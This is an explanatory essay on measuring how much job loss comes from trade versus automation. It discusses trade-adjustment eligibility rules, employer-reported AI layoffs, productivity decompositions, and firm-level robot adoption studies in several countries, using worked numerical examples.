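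3. Imports of competing goods or services had risen.
4. The rise in imports had "contributed importantly" to the job losses and to the fall in sales or production.

Investigators sent questionnaires to the firm and its customers, and could issue a subpoena to anyone who didn't reply within 20 days. They compared employment, sales and imports with their levels a year earlier. Then they estimated how much of the decline came from imports and looked for other events that might "lessen or sever the causal nexus".

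The fourth condition required an important contribution from imports, which the law defined as a cause that is "important but not necessarily more important than any other cause". Citing the Senate's report on the law, the court in *United Steelworkers v. U.S. Secretary of Labor* added that the cause had to be significantly more than trivial. The court also emphasised whether the firm's customers had switched to imports.

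Asking customers was an improvement on asking the employer, because only the customers know where their orders went when a plant's sales fell. Their answers help establish whether a domestic or a foreign rival gained the business, which studies of a single firm don't show.

The answers can still mislead. Suppose a customer buys 60 pumps from an American factory and 40 from abroad. In a recession it buys only 20 American pumps and 30 foreign ones. An investigator looking for customers who bought more imports would miss this one, because its imports fell. But if the customer had kept buying 60 per cent of its pumps from the American factory, it would have bought 30 there instead of 20. The factory therefore lost ten sales to imports and 30 to the recession.

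A plant closure did not by itself meet the test. After PPG Industries shut a sheet-glass plant in Mount Vernon, Ohio, in June 1976, the unions petitioned on behalf of its workers. The certifying officer refused the petition because he or she found that imports had not contributed importantly, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in *United Glass and Ceramic Workers of North America, AFL CIO v. Marshall*.

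The legal test also differs from the counterfactual one. If robots and imports were each enough to close a plant, imports could count as an important cause even though the plant would have closed without them. Officials also certified whole groups of workers, so everyone in a group could apply for help even if imports explained only part of the firm's decline. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2020) estimates that 76,920 workers became eligible in the 2018 fiscal year. That figure counts people who met a legal standard after somebody filed a petition for them, not jobs lost to trade.

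Automation had no equivalent test. When a policy organisation asked the department in 2019 to include workers affected by automation, it replied in 2020 that it had no legal authority to do so. Workers could therefore be excluded even when imports had prompted the automation. If imports push the pump factory into buying robots, and it then cuts 30 jobs while its sales and production grow, that growth means the workers fail the second condition. Staff at the closed rival fail too if their customers went to the automated factory rather than to importers.

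The programme's termination provision took effect on 1 July 2022, and the U.S. Department of Labor may no longer accept or decide petitions. By March 2025, 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers were awaiting a decision, according to the Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Fact Sheet* (2025). A bill to revive the programme, the U.S. Congress' *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026), went to a House committee in March 2026.

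### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

Now that the government survey is gone, the most widely quoted US figures on technology and layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that employers hire to help laid-off staff find work. It totals the job cuts that employers announce by the reason they give, and has listed AI as a separate reason since 2023.

Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026 and named AI as a reason for 20,992 of them, or 28 per cent, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). In the first eleven months of the year, they named AI as a reason for 142,393 cuts, about 21 per cent of all those announced. The total number of cuts linked to AI since 2023 is 214,218.

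The monthly counts of job cuts that employers attribute to AI vary widely. Employers cited AI for 142 cuts in December 2025 (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Challenger Report December 2025*, 2026) and for 38,579 in May 2026 (CME Group, 2026). By October the figure had dropped to 1,265, before rising more than sixteenfold in November. AI can't have stopped replacing people in October and started again a few weeks later. A few large announcements can dominate a month, and some concern cuts that are years away. Procter & Gamble, for instance, announced in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, and named AI among its reasons.

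The annual comparison is also hard to interpret because some companies that blamed AI for cuts in 2026 might have blamed "restructuring" a year earlier. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) shows that announced cuts of all kinds fell from 1,170,821 in the first eleven months of 2025 to 692,510 in the same months of 2026. Over the same period, cuts attributed to AI rose from 54,694 to 142,393, while cuts for which employers did not cite AI roughly halved, from about 1.12 million to 550,000. These totals are consistent with either a change in the reasons companies gave or AI replacing many more people in 2026.

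Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. A chief executive who blames AI can present the layoffs to investors as a sign of progress, while one who blames falling sales or past overhiring admits to a problem. A company may also cut staff because it expects AI to do their work later, and that expectation may be wrong.

Employers also have reasons not to cite AI when they cut jobs, since doing so can provoke a union, upset customers and alarm the remaining staff. Many managers won't know how much of a cut to attribute to software that made each team slightly faster. A company that shrinks by not replacing people who leave has no layoff to announce.

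New York State requires larger employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs, and in March 2025 it added a box to the notice form for layoffs due to "technological innovation or automation". In the first months no employer ticked it, although companies were publicly attributing thousands of job cuts to AI at the time. This suggests that the number of job losses employers attribute to AI depends heavily on who is asking and what the employer stands to gain or lose by answering. It doesn't prove that any employer gave contradictory answers, because the two sets of employers aren't the same.

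US Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter on layoffs due to AI, jobs left unfilled because of AI, and related hiring and retraining. Counting unfilled jobs would correct a serious omission in the layoff figures, but employers would still decide for themselves which changes AI had caused.

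No such form can capture automation's effect on rival firms. If an insurer without AI loses customers to one that uses it and then closes an office, it will probably cite the closure or poor market conditions. In 2025 employers attributed 191,480 job cuts to closing a store, unit or department, about three and a half times as many as they attributed to AI. Nobody knows how many of those closures resulted from a competitor's technology.

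### Dividing the losses by arithmetic

In *The Myth and the Reality of Manufacturing in America* (2015), Michael Hicks and Srikant Devaraj, economists at Ball State University in Indiana, attributed almost 88 per cent of the manufacturing jobs lost between 2000 and 2010 to productivity growth and about 13 per cent to trade. (The shares total slightly more than 100 because domestic demand had a small effect in the opposite direction.) They didn't use employers' answers, so they avoided the problem of employers' motives. Journalists often cited the study as evidence that robots, rather than imports, had caused the loss of American factory jobs.

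The method starts from two facts that are true by definition:

employment = output / output per worker

output = domestic purchases + exports − imports.

Suppose a country's pump industry employs 100 people, each making ten pumps a week, and nobody imports or exports pumps. Ten years later, customers still buy 1,000 pumps a week, but 100 of them are imported. The domestic industry makes the other 900 with 60 workers, each making 15, so it has lost 40 jobs.

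At the old rate of ten pumps per worker, making 900 pumps would take 90 people, so ten of the lost jobs are attributed to trade. At the new rate of 15 per worker, the same 900 pumps need only 60 people, so the other 30 lost jobs are attributed to productivity. The shares are therefore 75 per cent for productivity and 25 per cent for trade.

The order of the steps affects the answer, even though the facts about the industry stay the same. If the rise in productivity is counted first, the industry needs about 67 workers to make the original 1,000 pumps, so 33 of the lost jobs are attributed to productivity and only seven to trade. Productivity's share becomes 83 per cent and trade's 17 per cent.

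A more serious difficulty is that the arithmetic holds output fixed. Hicks and Devaraj calculated that, at the productivity of 2000, American manufacturers would have needed 20.9 million workers to produce what they made in 2010, when they employed 12.1 million. The gap of 8.8 million is larger than the number of jobs that manufacturing lost over the decade. It can't be the number that productivity growth destroyed, because American factories that needed over 70 per cent more labour for the same output would have had much higher costs, and some customers would have bought imports while others would have bought less.

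The original pump factory, which went from 100 workers making 1,000 pumps to 70 making 1,400, illustrates the same mistake. Making 1,400 pumps at the old productivity would take 140 workers, so the accounting attributes a gain of 40 jobs to higher sales and a loss of 70 to productivity. But the robots caused both changes, because sales rose only after the robots made the pumps cheaper. If the factory would have closed without the robots, they saved 70 jobs, even though the accounting still attributes a loss of 70 to productivity.

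### Why higher productivity need not mean automation

Susan Houseman, an economist at the W.E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, argued in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (2018) that people had misread the productivity figures. Her main objection was that output per worker can rise for reasons other than automation, including trade.

For example, suppose the pump industry that lost 40 jobs began with two factories. In the modern one, 60 workers made 900 pumps a week, and in the old one, 40 workers made 100. The old factory then lost its customers to imports and closed, while the modern one carried on as before. The industry's average weekly output per worker rose from 10 pumps to 15 because the least productive workers were no longer in the average.

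The totals are the same as before, so the calculation again attributes 75 per cent of the losses to productivity and 25 per cent to trade, although imports eliminated all 40 jobs and neither factory bought a machine. The example exaggerates the productivity gap between the two factories, but the same error occurs whenever foreign competition closes plants with below-average productivity.

Moving work abroad can have a similar effect. If a manufacturer keeps its highly automated processes at home and sends the assembly work overseas, its remaining American staff will produce more per person, even if none of them works differently. The statistics then show higher productivity, which a reader may wrongly attribute to new robots.

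Houseman's other well-known objection rests on her finding that much of the growth in American manufacturing output came from one fairly small part of manufacturing, the computer and electronics industry. Output in the rest of manufacturing grew much more slowly. For decades, official figures had shown total manufacturing output growing strongly while factory employment stagnated or fell, which looked like automation.

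Computers have this effect because statisticians adjust output for quality. Suppose a factory with 100 workers makes 1,000 computers a year, and next year's model costs the same but is twice as powerful. After the adjustment, the factory's output and its output per worker have both roughly doubled. The adjustment is sensible because customers get more computing for their money. But the same 100 people still assemble 1,000 machines, and the improvement came from better chip and product design rather than from robots on the assembly line.

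An industry like this can distort the total even if it is small. If it accounts for a tenth of manufacturing output and grows by 20 per cent in a year while the rest doesn't grow, manufacturing as a whole grows by 2 per cent. Someone who sees only the total might think that factories everywhere were producing more with fewer people. Houseman also pointed out that much of the production of computers had moved to Asia while the American industry's measured output soared.

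Calculating the shares separately for each industry would limit the distortion from computers, but it would not solve the problem of the two pump factories, because they belong to the same industry. Houseman's critique also does not establish that trade caused the losses that Hicks and Devaraj assigned to productivity. Some factories did automate, which raised their output per worker. The critique shows that economists cannot use the productivity figures alone to determine how many factories did.

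Records of individual factories give more detail than industry totals. Teresa Fort, Justin Pierce and Peter Schott used US Census Bureau records of this kind from 1977 to 2012 for *New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (2018). They found that many manufacturing jobs were lost when whole plants closed. Some of those plants belonged to firms that went out of business, and others to firms that survived.

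The idea of an always-surviving firm is harder to apply to a company with several factories. A company with five factories may install robots in two and close the other three. It would count as one surviving firm with a smaller workforce in firm-level data, but as two surviving factories and three closed ones in factory-level data.

The records still can't show why a plant closed. The company might have moved the work to its automated factories or to Mexico, or lost the plant's customers to a Chinese competitor. Fort, Pierce and Schott concluded that the evidence supported both trade and technology as explanations, and stressed that the total contribution of either was hard to estimate.

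## Comparing firms that automated with firms that did not

When records of plants and firms show who bought robots and when, economists can compare employment at the buyers, before and after the purchase, with employment at other firms over the same years. These studies usually find that firms employ more people after they automate, which is the main statistical support for the view that robots protect jobs. But firms that are already growing buy more robots, and the studies seldom count the jobs that are lost or kept depending on whether a firm closes.

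### Event studies and matched comparisons

An event study is a form of difference-in-differences that lines firms up by the time since an event, such as buying a first robot. If one factory bought its first robot in 1998 and another in 2006, both years count as year 0. For each year before and after the purchase, the economist measures the gap in average employment between buyers and firms without robots, then subtracts the gap in the year before the purchase from every year's gap.

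The table gives three invented results, with the gap in per cent.

| Employment growth at the buyers | Year −3 | Year −2 | Year −1 | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with the purchase | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 | +6 | +9 |
| Continues as before | −6 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +6 | +9 |
| Slows after the purchase | −6 | −3 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |

In every row, the buyers' employment has risen relative to other firms' by year 2. In the first row, employment in the two groups moved together until the purchase, so the robots are a plausible cause of the 9 per cent gain. In the second, the buyers were already gaining 3 per cent a year and continued at the same pace, so the robots may have changed nothing. In the third, the buyers would have been 9 per cent ahead by year 2 if their earlier growth had continued, but they are only 3 per cent ahead. The robots may therefore have reduced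 their employment by 6 per cent compared with what it would have been, even though it rose. That isn't certain, because rapid growth often slows by itself.

Firms that buy robots may also differ from other firms in size, products or exports, so economists try to compare firms that were alike before the purchase. Suppose 50 large firms each have a 40 per cent chance of buying robots, and 50 small firms each have a 10 per cent chance. Twenty large firms and five small ones buy. Large firms then make up 80 per cent of the buyers but 40 per cent of the other firms, so a boom that happened to favour large firms would look like an effect of robots.

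One solution is to estimate each firm's chance of buying, known as its propensity score, and give more weight to firms whose choice was less likely. Each buyer counts 1/p times, where p is its chance of buying, and each non-buyer counts 1/(1 − p) times. The 20 large buyers count 2.5 times each and the five small ones count ten times each, which gives 50 of each size. Weighting the 30 large and 45 small non-buyers also gives 50 of each, so the two groups now have the same mix of sizes.

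This only balances characteristics that appear in the data. A large new order, for example, may not.

### Adopters and non-adopters in Spain

In *Robots and firms* (2019), Koch, Manuylov and Smolka used an annual survey of around 1,900 Spanish manufacturers that asked whether they had robots. The data run from 1990 to 2016 and cover some 5,500 firms in total. Firms that had started using robots by 1998 increased their employment by more than 50 per cent between 1998 and 2016, while firms that never used robots cut theirs by more than 20 per cent.

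That figure includes only firms that stayed in the survey for all 27 years. The number of annual observations implies that there were just 25 robot users and 63 other firms. The figure doesn't show how many firms in either group closed, and closures could change the comparison a great deal. The robot users in the figure employed about 150 people in 2016 for every 100 in 1998. If a third of the original robot users had closed by then, and all had started at the same size, the whole group would have had no more jobs in 2016 than in 1998. If instead a third of the other firms had closed, that group would have lost nearly half its jobs rather than a fifth.

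The two groups also differed from the start. Firms in the top quarter for output when they entered the survey were 15 percentage points more likely to go on to adopt robots than firms in the bottom quarter, even after Koch and colleagues allowed for other differences. Exporters were also more likely to adopt robots.

Koch and colleagues tried to correct for this in their main estimates, which use a larger sample of 4,446 firms that had no robots when they first took part. Of these firms, 646 adopted robots later. The researchers compared changes within each firm with changes at other firms in the same industry and year. In one version they also allowed for differences in productivity, skills, exports and other characteristics four years earlier. In another they reweighted the firms by propensity score.

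In both versions, the estimated rise in employment is a little over 10 per cent within four years of adoption. Output rose by almost 25 per cent, and labour costs as a share of output fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. Most firms in the survey reported on their use of robots only every four years, so some may have had robots for up to seven years by the four-year mark. The employment gain is far smaller than the gap in the opening figure, but it also covers a much shorter period.

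Koch and colleagues tested whether output was already unusually high at firms that would be using robots four years later. Before any correction, it was 7.4 per cent higher. Reweighting reduced the difference only to 7.2 per cent, but it was no longer statistically significant, mainly because the margin of error had grown. The researchers took the loss of significance as a sign that their method dealt with selection reasonably well. Adjusting for earlier characteristics reduced the difference more, to 4.7 per cent, which was also not significant. The true effect of robots could therefore be smaller than the study's estimates suggest.

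These estimates don't require a firm to survive until 2016, so they are less selective than the opening figure. They still don't count closures as job losses, because they use the logarithm of employment, which is undefined when a firm has no workers. If a factory bought robots, grew from 100 workers to 110 and then went bankrupt, it would count as a 10 per cent gain.

The adopters' gains may also look larger than they are because adopters take business from non-adopters. Koch and colleagues estimated that non-adopters lose about 10 per cent of their jobs when robot-using firms' share of industry sales rises from zero to half.

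### Gains for Dutch firms and losses for some of their workers

Daron Acemoglu's work on American robots supports the opposing view, but he has also found job gains at firms that adopt robots. In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) linked trade records to data on Dutch firms and their employees between 2009 and 2020. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had imported more than about €2,500 worth of robots. Only 218 of the 46,914 firms qualified, but they employed 6.8 per cent of the workers.

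Compared with similar firms that did not adopt robots, firms that did increased output by 14.9 per cent and employment, measured in hours, by 4.3 per cent. The share of their output that went to workers fell by 4.6 percentage points. Some estimates compare the beginning and end of the 12-year period, so they can include only firms open at both dates. Others use annual data, in which a firm can appear until it closes. The main results include no estimate of how robots affected firms' survival.

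The Dutch data also let researchers follow individual workers. Acemoglu and colleagues separated workers whose tasks robots could take over, whom they call directly affected, from everyone else. They identified the directly affected workers in three ways: as blue-collar workers with routine tasks, as people in occupations that involve work robots can do (such as welding or painting), and as people with at most ten years of schooling. The table shows the approximate change in hourly wages after a firm adopted robots.

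| How the study defines directly affected workers | Directly affected workers | The same, with worker fixed effects | Other workers | The same, with worker fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine blue-collar work | −5.4% | −0.8% | +3.4% | +1.5% |
| Occupations that robots can replace | −6.1% | −1.4% | +3.2% | +1.4% |
| Little schooling | −6.9% | −1.3% | +4.9% | +1.8% |

Worker fixed effects give each person their own baseline, so the estimate depends on how each person's wage changed. Without them, average pay can move even when nobody's wage changes. If a factory hires an engineer at €40 an hour to work alongside technicians on €30, average pay outside the automated tasks goes up.

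Acemoglu and colleagues looked for such changes in who worked at the firms but found little evidence that robots had caused any. They concluded that the estimates shrink mainly because firms that later adopted robots already employed people with higher earning potential in jobs that robots couldn't do, and those people's wages grew faster. In a simpler comparison, some of that growth would look like an effect of the robots.

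According to the paper, worker fixed effects reduce the results by about half. That is true of other workers' gains, but the loss for routine blue-collar workers shrinks by about 85 per cent, to a figure statistically indistinguishable from zero. The evidence that these workers fell behind their colleagues is firmer. Their wages dropped by 2.3 per cent relative to those of everyone else at the same firm in the same year.

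Employment shows a similar split. Total hours at adopting firms rose, but hours in the worker-level data, which leave out many new recruits, fell by about 2 per cent once the estimates included worker fixed effects. Directly affected workers also became about one percentage point less likely than their colleagues to remain in work. The difference is small, but Dutch law makes dismissal difficult and may have prevented or delayed some layoffs. Workers stay in the data for a year after becoming unemployed, so the job losses can include people whose employer closed, but the study doesn't count them separately.

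The Spanish evidence on workers is more favourable. In *Robots and Firms*, a later version of their study, Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020) report no fall in employment at adopting firms for any type of worker, including the low-skilled. They contrast this with Anders Humlum's Danish study, in which adopters replaced production workers with engineers and technicians. The Spanish survey recorded how many workers of each type a firm employed but didn't follow individuals, so a firm could replace all its welders with other low-skilled staff and the data would show no change.

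### Do robots make firms grow, or do growing firms buy robots?

A robot is a better investment for a firm that sells a lot. Suppose it costs €100,000 and saves €1 on every pump. At the pump factory, which makes 1,000 a week, the robot pays for itself in about two years. At the smaller rival, which makes 250, it takes almost eight. If the rival won enough orders to quadruple its output, it would need more staff and could also justify buying the robot. An economist would see a robot arrive and employment rise, although the orders caused both.

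American data fit this explanation. Using US Census Bureau records, Acemoglu and a different group of co-authors (2023) found that firms which adopted AI, robotics, cloud computing or specialised software were already larger and growing faster before these technologies became widely available. The firms' employment trends changed little afterwards, as with the invented firms whose growth continued as before. The paper concludes that selection explains the pattern better than an effect of the technology does.

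The American comparison relies on when the technologies spread rather than when each firm bought them, so it could miss a brief rise or fall in employment around the purchase. It also provides little evidence about closures, because the findings concern employment growth and a firm has to be open to report which technologies it uses. A firm that bought robots and failed before it could report them would not appear among the adopters.

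Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, examined the timing more closely among 57,110 French manufacturers between 1994 and 2013, 859 of which imported robots. In a simple comparison, employment was about 11 per cent higher after a firm's first robot import, which resembles the Spanish result. But future importers had already grown by about 9 per cent relative to other firms in the few years before importing. Their lead peaked about a year after the import and then shrank. The pattern is closest to that of the invented firms whose growth slowed. It could arise if rising demand led firms to hire and automate, and the robots then reduced the number of people they needed.

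It would also fit a temporary boom that ended. To separate the two, Bonfiglioli and colleagues needed a reason for automating that had nothing to do with a firm's order book. They calculated each firm's exposure to robots by multiplying two numbers from the start of the period:

exposure = suitability of the industry × replaceability of the firm's jobs.

They measured an industry's suitability for robots by the share of its capital that consisted of robots, excluding the firm being studied. They measured how replaceable a firm's workers were by its mix of occupations in 1994. Unskilled industrial workers, for instance, scored 0.7 out of 1, while engineers scored zero. Both measures matter because a firm has little reason to automate unless robots suit its industry and can replace its workers. A surge in the firm's orders in 2005 couldn't have changed either measure.

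More exposed firms were more likely to import robots later, and they lost jobs relative to less exposed ones. Employment grew more slowly at a firm at the 75th percentile for replaceable jobs than at one at the 25th, and the gap was 0.36 percentage points a year larger in an industry well suited to robots than in a poorly suited one. Over a decade, that difference comes to roughly 3.5 per cent of the first firm's jobs. The result held when Bonfiglioli and colleagues compared exporters that sold the same main product, and when they allowed for initial differences in skills and equipment.

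They also estimated how much of the growth at adopting firms came from demand. Employment at firms that began importing robots grew 2.44 percentage points a year faster than at other firms. By their calculation, rising demand added 5.25 points and automation subtracted 2.81. If that is right, robots reduced employment at these firms, although a simple comparison suggests that they increased it.

The calculation is valid only if exposure affects jobs solely by leading firms to import robots. That is doubtful, because when Bonfiglioli and colleagues repeated the analysis using only firms that never imported a robot, exposure reduced employment by the same amount. Those firms made up 98 per cent of the sample, so the main result is largely about firms with no recorded robots.

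Some of them may have bought robots from French suppliers, which import records would miss. Others may have lost customers to automated rivals. Firms with many unskilled workers may also have declined for unrelated reasons, such as cheap imports, in industries where robots were common. The study controls for several industry characteristics, including total imports at the start, but not for every later shock. The evidence that exposed firms lost jobs is therefore stronger than the evidence that their own robots caused the losses. The estimate behind the division into 5.25 and −2.81 is also imprecise and not statistically significant at the usual level.

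Estimates also depend on how automation is defined. Aghion's team found job gains in France, but studied industrial equipment in general, not only robots. When Bonfiglioli and colleagues widened their measure to include other machines for lifting, handling and welding, the estimated job loss halved and was no longer statistically significant. Robots may replace people more often than other machines do, which would make the two French results compatible.

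The French results include only some of the jobs lost at firms that closed. The study measures each firm's employment from its first year in the data to its last, and it does not include survival as an outcome. If a firm shrank from 100 workers to 80 and then shut, the estimate includes the 20 jobs lost before the closure but not the 80 lost when it closed.

### Grants and tax breaks that resemble an experiment

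A fairer test would take firms that all wanted new machines and compare those that got help paying for them with those that did not. Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (2025), in *Winners and Losers of Technology Grants*, found such a case in Finland. Between 1994 and 2018, regional offices used Finnish and EU money to help small and medium-sized manufacturers buy new technology, including robots, laser cutters and computer-controlled machine tools. A typical grant was about €80,000 and covered 15 to 35 per cent of the cost.

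Officials turned down about 15 per cent of applications, some for reasons that had little to do with how well the firm was likely to perform. For example, the regional budget had run out, or the firm had already started the project or missed a deadline. Other reasons did reflect the firm's prospects, so Hirvonen and colleagues also used the reports that officials wrote about each application. They trained a program to predict from the wording whether an application would succeed, and used the predicted chance as a propensity score. Applications for a flatbed laser and an engraving machine both scored 0.94 and drew favourable assessments, but only the laser got a grant.

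Winners and losers had similar trends in employment and investment before they applied. Afterwards the winners invested much more, and the main estimate is that the grant raised their employment by 23 per cent relative to the losers. Revenue rose by about 30 per cent. Hirvonen and colleagues found no detectable change in productivity, in the education of the workforce or in the share of revenue that went to workers. They got similar results when they compared the winners with similar firms that had never applied.

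This is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of robot buyers with other firms, but most of these firms weren't trying to replace people. In their applications, 74 per cent mentioned expansion and only 14 per cent gave reasons to do with their workforce. One manufacturer of engine pistons bought a robotic arm and a computer-controlled machine tool mainly because it couldn't make better pistons with its old equipment. The stable productivity and labour share also suggest that firms expanded without automating much. The study shows that subsidised machinery can create jobs at small firms, but it reveals little about a factory that buys robots to cut its wage bill.

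Hirvonen and colleagues' main sample includes only firms that were present from five years before the grant application to five years after it. When they relaxed that requirement, the employment effect was larger. They also measured survival directly and found that the grants increased it by less than 5 per cent over the first three years and by 10 per cent or less within five years.

That estimate is one of the few that address whether investment in machinery keeps firms open, but it may not isolate the effect of the machines. Officials sometimes refused a grant because the firm was being restructured or owed tax, and such firms are more likely to close with or without new machines. Hirvonen and colleagues identified ten rejected applicants that had little chance of a grant because of their finances or the owner's history, and the study's results held without these firms. Officials may also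 have noticed less obvious differences that the text scores did not capture. The grant money itself can also help a struggling firm, whatever the firm buys with it.

The programme was also meant to exclude firms in financial difficulty. Those are the firms most likely to need automation to survive, so the Finnish data can't show how often automation saves a failing firm. Officials could refuse grants that might harm local competitors, so the firms that received grants are poor evidence on business stealing.

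American tax law allows a similar comparison on a much larger scale. Under a rule called bonus depreciation, a firm can deduct a large part of the cost of new equipment from its taxable profits immediately instead of over many years. An early deduction is worth more than a late one, so the rule makes equipment cheaper. The savings are largest for equipment that firms would otherwise write off slowly. Economists can therefore compare firms that gained a lot from the rule with firms that gained little, instead of comparing firms that chose to invest with firms that did not.

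Hirvonen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Curtis and co-authors, which found that this tax break increased employment but not productivity, much as the Finnish grants did. However, the tax break applies to many kinds of equipment, so its effects can't be attributed to robots alone. A firm that is losing money also has no current profits from which to deduct the cost, so the tax break gives the least immediate help to firms in danger of closing. A rise in employment doesn't show whether the tax break kept any of those firms open.

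### Do robots keep firms open?

There is little direct evidence on whether robots help firms survive, even though the argument that robots save jobs depends on the answer. Closure rates at firms with and without robots are hard to compare because a firm has to survive long enough to buy a robot.

Suppose 100 firms are open in 1990 and robots have no effect on survival. Forty firms close by 2000, and 30 of the remaining 60 then buy robots. Ten of the buyers and ten of the other 30 close by 2010. In total, a third of the firms that bought robots have closed, compared with 71 per cent (50 of 70) of the firms that never did. Robots appear to have more than halved the closure rate, although they had no effect. Medical researchers call this error immortal time bias, because patients who receive a treatment late must have survived until then.

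Economists can correct this by starting the count when a firm buys robots and comparing it with similar firms that were open on the same date. In the example, ten of the 30 firms in each group then close, and the false benefit disappears. The comparison would still be biased if the purchase were related to the firm's prospects. For example, a bank may lend money for robots only to firms it expects to survive.

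The Spanish study comes closest to a direct estimate for robots. Koch and colleagues examined whether firms became more likely to close as robots spread through their industry. When robot-using firms' share of sales rose from zero to half, a robot-using firm's chance of closing in the next period fell by about 2 percentage points. But the study counts a firm as a robot user in every year if it used robots at any time in the survey, so being in that group depends partly on surviving long enough to buy them. Because the method follows changes as robots spread instead of comparing simple closure rates, the error may be smaller than in the example, or run in the opposite direction. The estimate still doesn't show what would have happened to the same firms without their robots.

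For firms that never used robots, the chance of closing rose by about 2.4 percentage points. These firms may have lost customers to competitors that had automated, but they didn't close because of a bad investment in automation. When Koch and colleagues allowed for differences between firms, the increase was about 2.9 points. When they also allowed for differences between industries in skills, capital and research spending, it was 2.1 points and no longer statistically significant. A separate measure, based on the number of robots installed in each industry, also pointed to more closures among non-adopters.

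Robots may also have spread fastest in industries where foreign competition was already forcing weaker firms to close. The Spanish estimates don't fully rule this out, so some of the additional closures might have happened even without automation.

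## Effects on rivals and on the whole industry

Firms without robots can lose jobs when their competitors automate, as seems to have happened in Spain. The industry as a whole loses jobs only if those losses are larger than the gains at the firms with robots. Two groups of economists have estimated the net effect in French manufacturing. One found that employment fell in industries where robots spread further, while the other found that it rose in industries that invested more in machinery. Both found that automating firms grew and their competitors shrank, so they disagree about which change was larger.

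### Jobs gained and lost through French robots

Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, studied 55,390 French manufacturers active from 2010 to 2015. They identified 598 that bought robots in those years, using customs and tax records, a government survey and information from robot suppliers about their customers. These 598 were about 1 per cent of the firms but employed 20 per cent of the workers. Twelve of the 21 manufacturers with more than 5,000 workers bought robots, compared with 37 of the 34,280 with ten or fewer.

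Hours worked at the robot buyers grew about 11 per cent more than at similar firms in the same industry. That figure gives a workshop with 20 employees the same weight as a carmaker with 20,000. When Acemoglu and colleagues weighted firms by employment, which makes more sense for counting total jobs, the difference fell to about 5 per cent.

They then calculated how much competition each firm faced from robot buyers:

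adoption by competitors = sum over industries of [share of the firm's sales in the industry × share of the industry's sales made by other firms that bought robots].

For example, suppose firms that have bought robots make 50 per cent of pump sales and 10 per cent of valve sales. For a firm without robots that sells only pumps, adoption by competitors is 50 per cent. For one that earns 80 per cent of its revenue from pumps and 20 per cent from valves, it is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42 per cent.

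Acemoglu and colleagues compared firms with the same main industry, so their estimate relies on differences like this one. When they weighted firms by employment, a 10-percentage-point increase in adoption by competitors was associated with a 2.5 per cent fall in a firm's employment. The firm that sells only pumps would therefore lose about 2 per cent more of its jobs than the one that also sells valves. At the same rate, an increase in competitors' adoption from zero to 50 per cent would reduce a firm's employment by 12.5 per cent, which is close to the Spanish estimate of about 10 per cent.

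Lower prices may explain the losses. Firms that bought robots cut their export prices by an estimated 1 to 6 per cent relative to other exporters, although most of these estimates are too imprecise to rule out no change.

Pumps and valves may differ in other ways, which weakens the comparison. If cheap imports hurt pump makers more than valve makers in those years, the firm that sold only pumps would have shrunk more for that reason, and the calculation would wrongly attribute the difference to its competitors' robots. The study has no instrument to separate the two causes. In the abstract of the published version, Acemoglu and colleagues describe the overall result as a negative "association" between robots and employment.

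### From single firms to the industry total

To find the net effect, Acemoglu and colleagues added the jobs gained at robot buyers to the jobs lost through competitors' robots:

gain: 0.035 × 0.20 = 0.7 per cent of all jobs

loss: −0.250 × 0.156 = −3.9 per cent

net effect: −3.2 per cent.

Employment at a robot buyer grows by 3.5 per cent (0.035) after allowing for competitors' robots, and robot buyers employ 20 per cent of all workers (0.20). The effect of competitors' robots is −0.250 in the weighted estimate. The 0.156 is lower than 0.20 because a firm can't take customers from itself. A robot buyer with 30 per cent of its industry's sales can take customers only from the firms that make the other 70 per cent.

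In an industry with 1,000 workers, firms that buy robots would gain 7 jobs, and competition from these firms would eliminate 39. Some of the 39 would be at the robot buyers themselves, because they also compete with one another.

The calculation assumes that every firm sells the same amount per worker, but robot buyers tended to sell more per worker than their competitors. An order that moved to a robot buyer therefore supported fewer jobs there than it had at the firm that lost it. Allowing for this raises the estimate from 0.156 to 0.193. The result also depends on how narrowly Acemoglu and colleagues defined the industries in which they compared firms. The table shows the effect of both choices, as a percentage of all jobs.

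| Firms compared within | Sales per worker | Gain at robot buyers | Loss from competitors' robots | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow industries | Assumed equal | +0.7 | −3.9 | −3.2 |
| Narrow industries | Actual | +0.7 | −4.8 | −4.1 |
| Broad industries | Assumed equal | +0.9 | −1.7 | −0.8 |
| Broad industries | Actual | +0.9 | −2.1 | −1.2 |

Acemoglu and colleagues reported the net effects of −3.2, −4.1 and −1.2 per cent. The −0.8 per cent figure isn't in their paper but follows from the same numbers. The choice of industry definition changes the result more than the correction for sales per worker does, and neither definition is obviously right. Narrow industries allow a closer comparison but leave less variation for estimating the effect.

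Chance also makes the total uncertain. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance, and economists usually call an estimate statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. The standard error is 0.107 for the effect of competitors' robots and 0.022 for the gain at robot buyers. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the net effect has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, and its true value could plausibly lie anywhere between a loss of 6.6 per cent and a gain of 0.2 per cent.

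Acemoglu and colleagues also compared whole industries, without separating gains from losses. Across 240 industries, an extra 20 percentage points of robot adoption went with a 2.6 per cent fall in employment, or 1.4 per cent when they compared only industries within the same broad group. All four of their industry-level estimates are negative, but none is statistically significant at the usual level. The estimates also come from the same firms as the main calculation, so they don't independently confirm it.

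### Firms missing from the French robot data

All these figures exclude firms that opened or closed between 2010 and 2015, which could bias the result in either direction.

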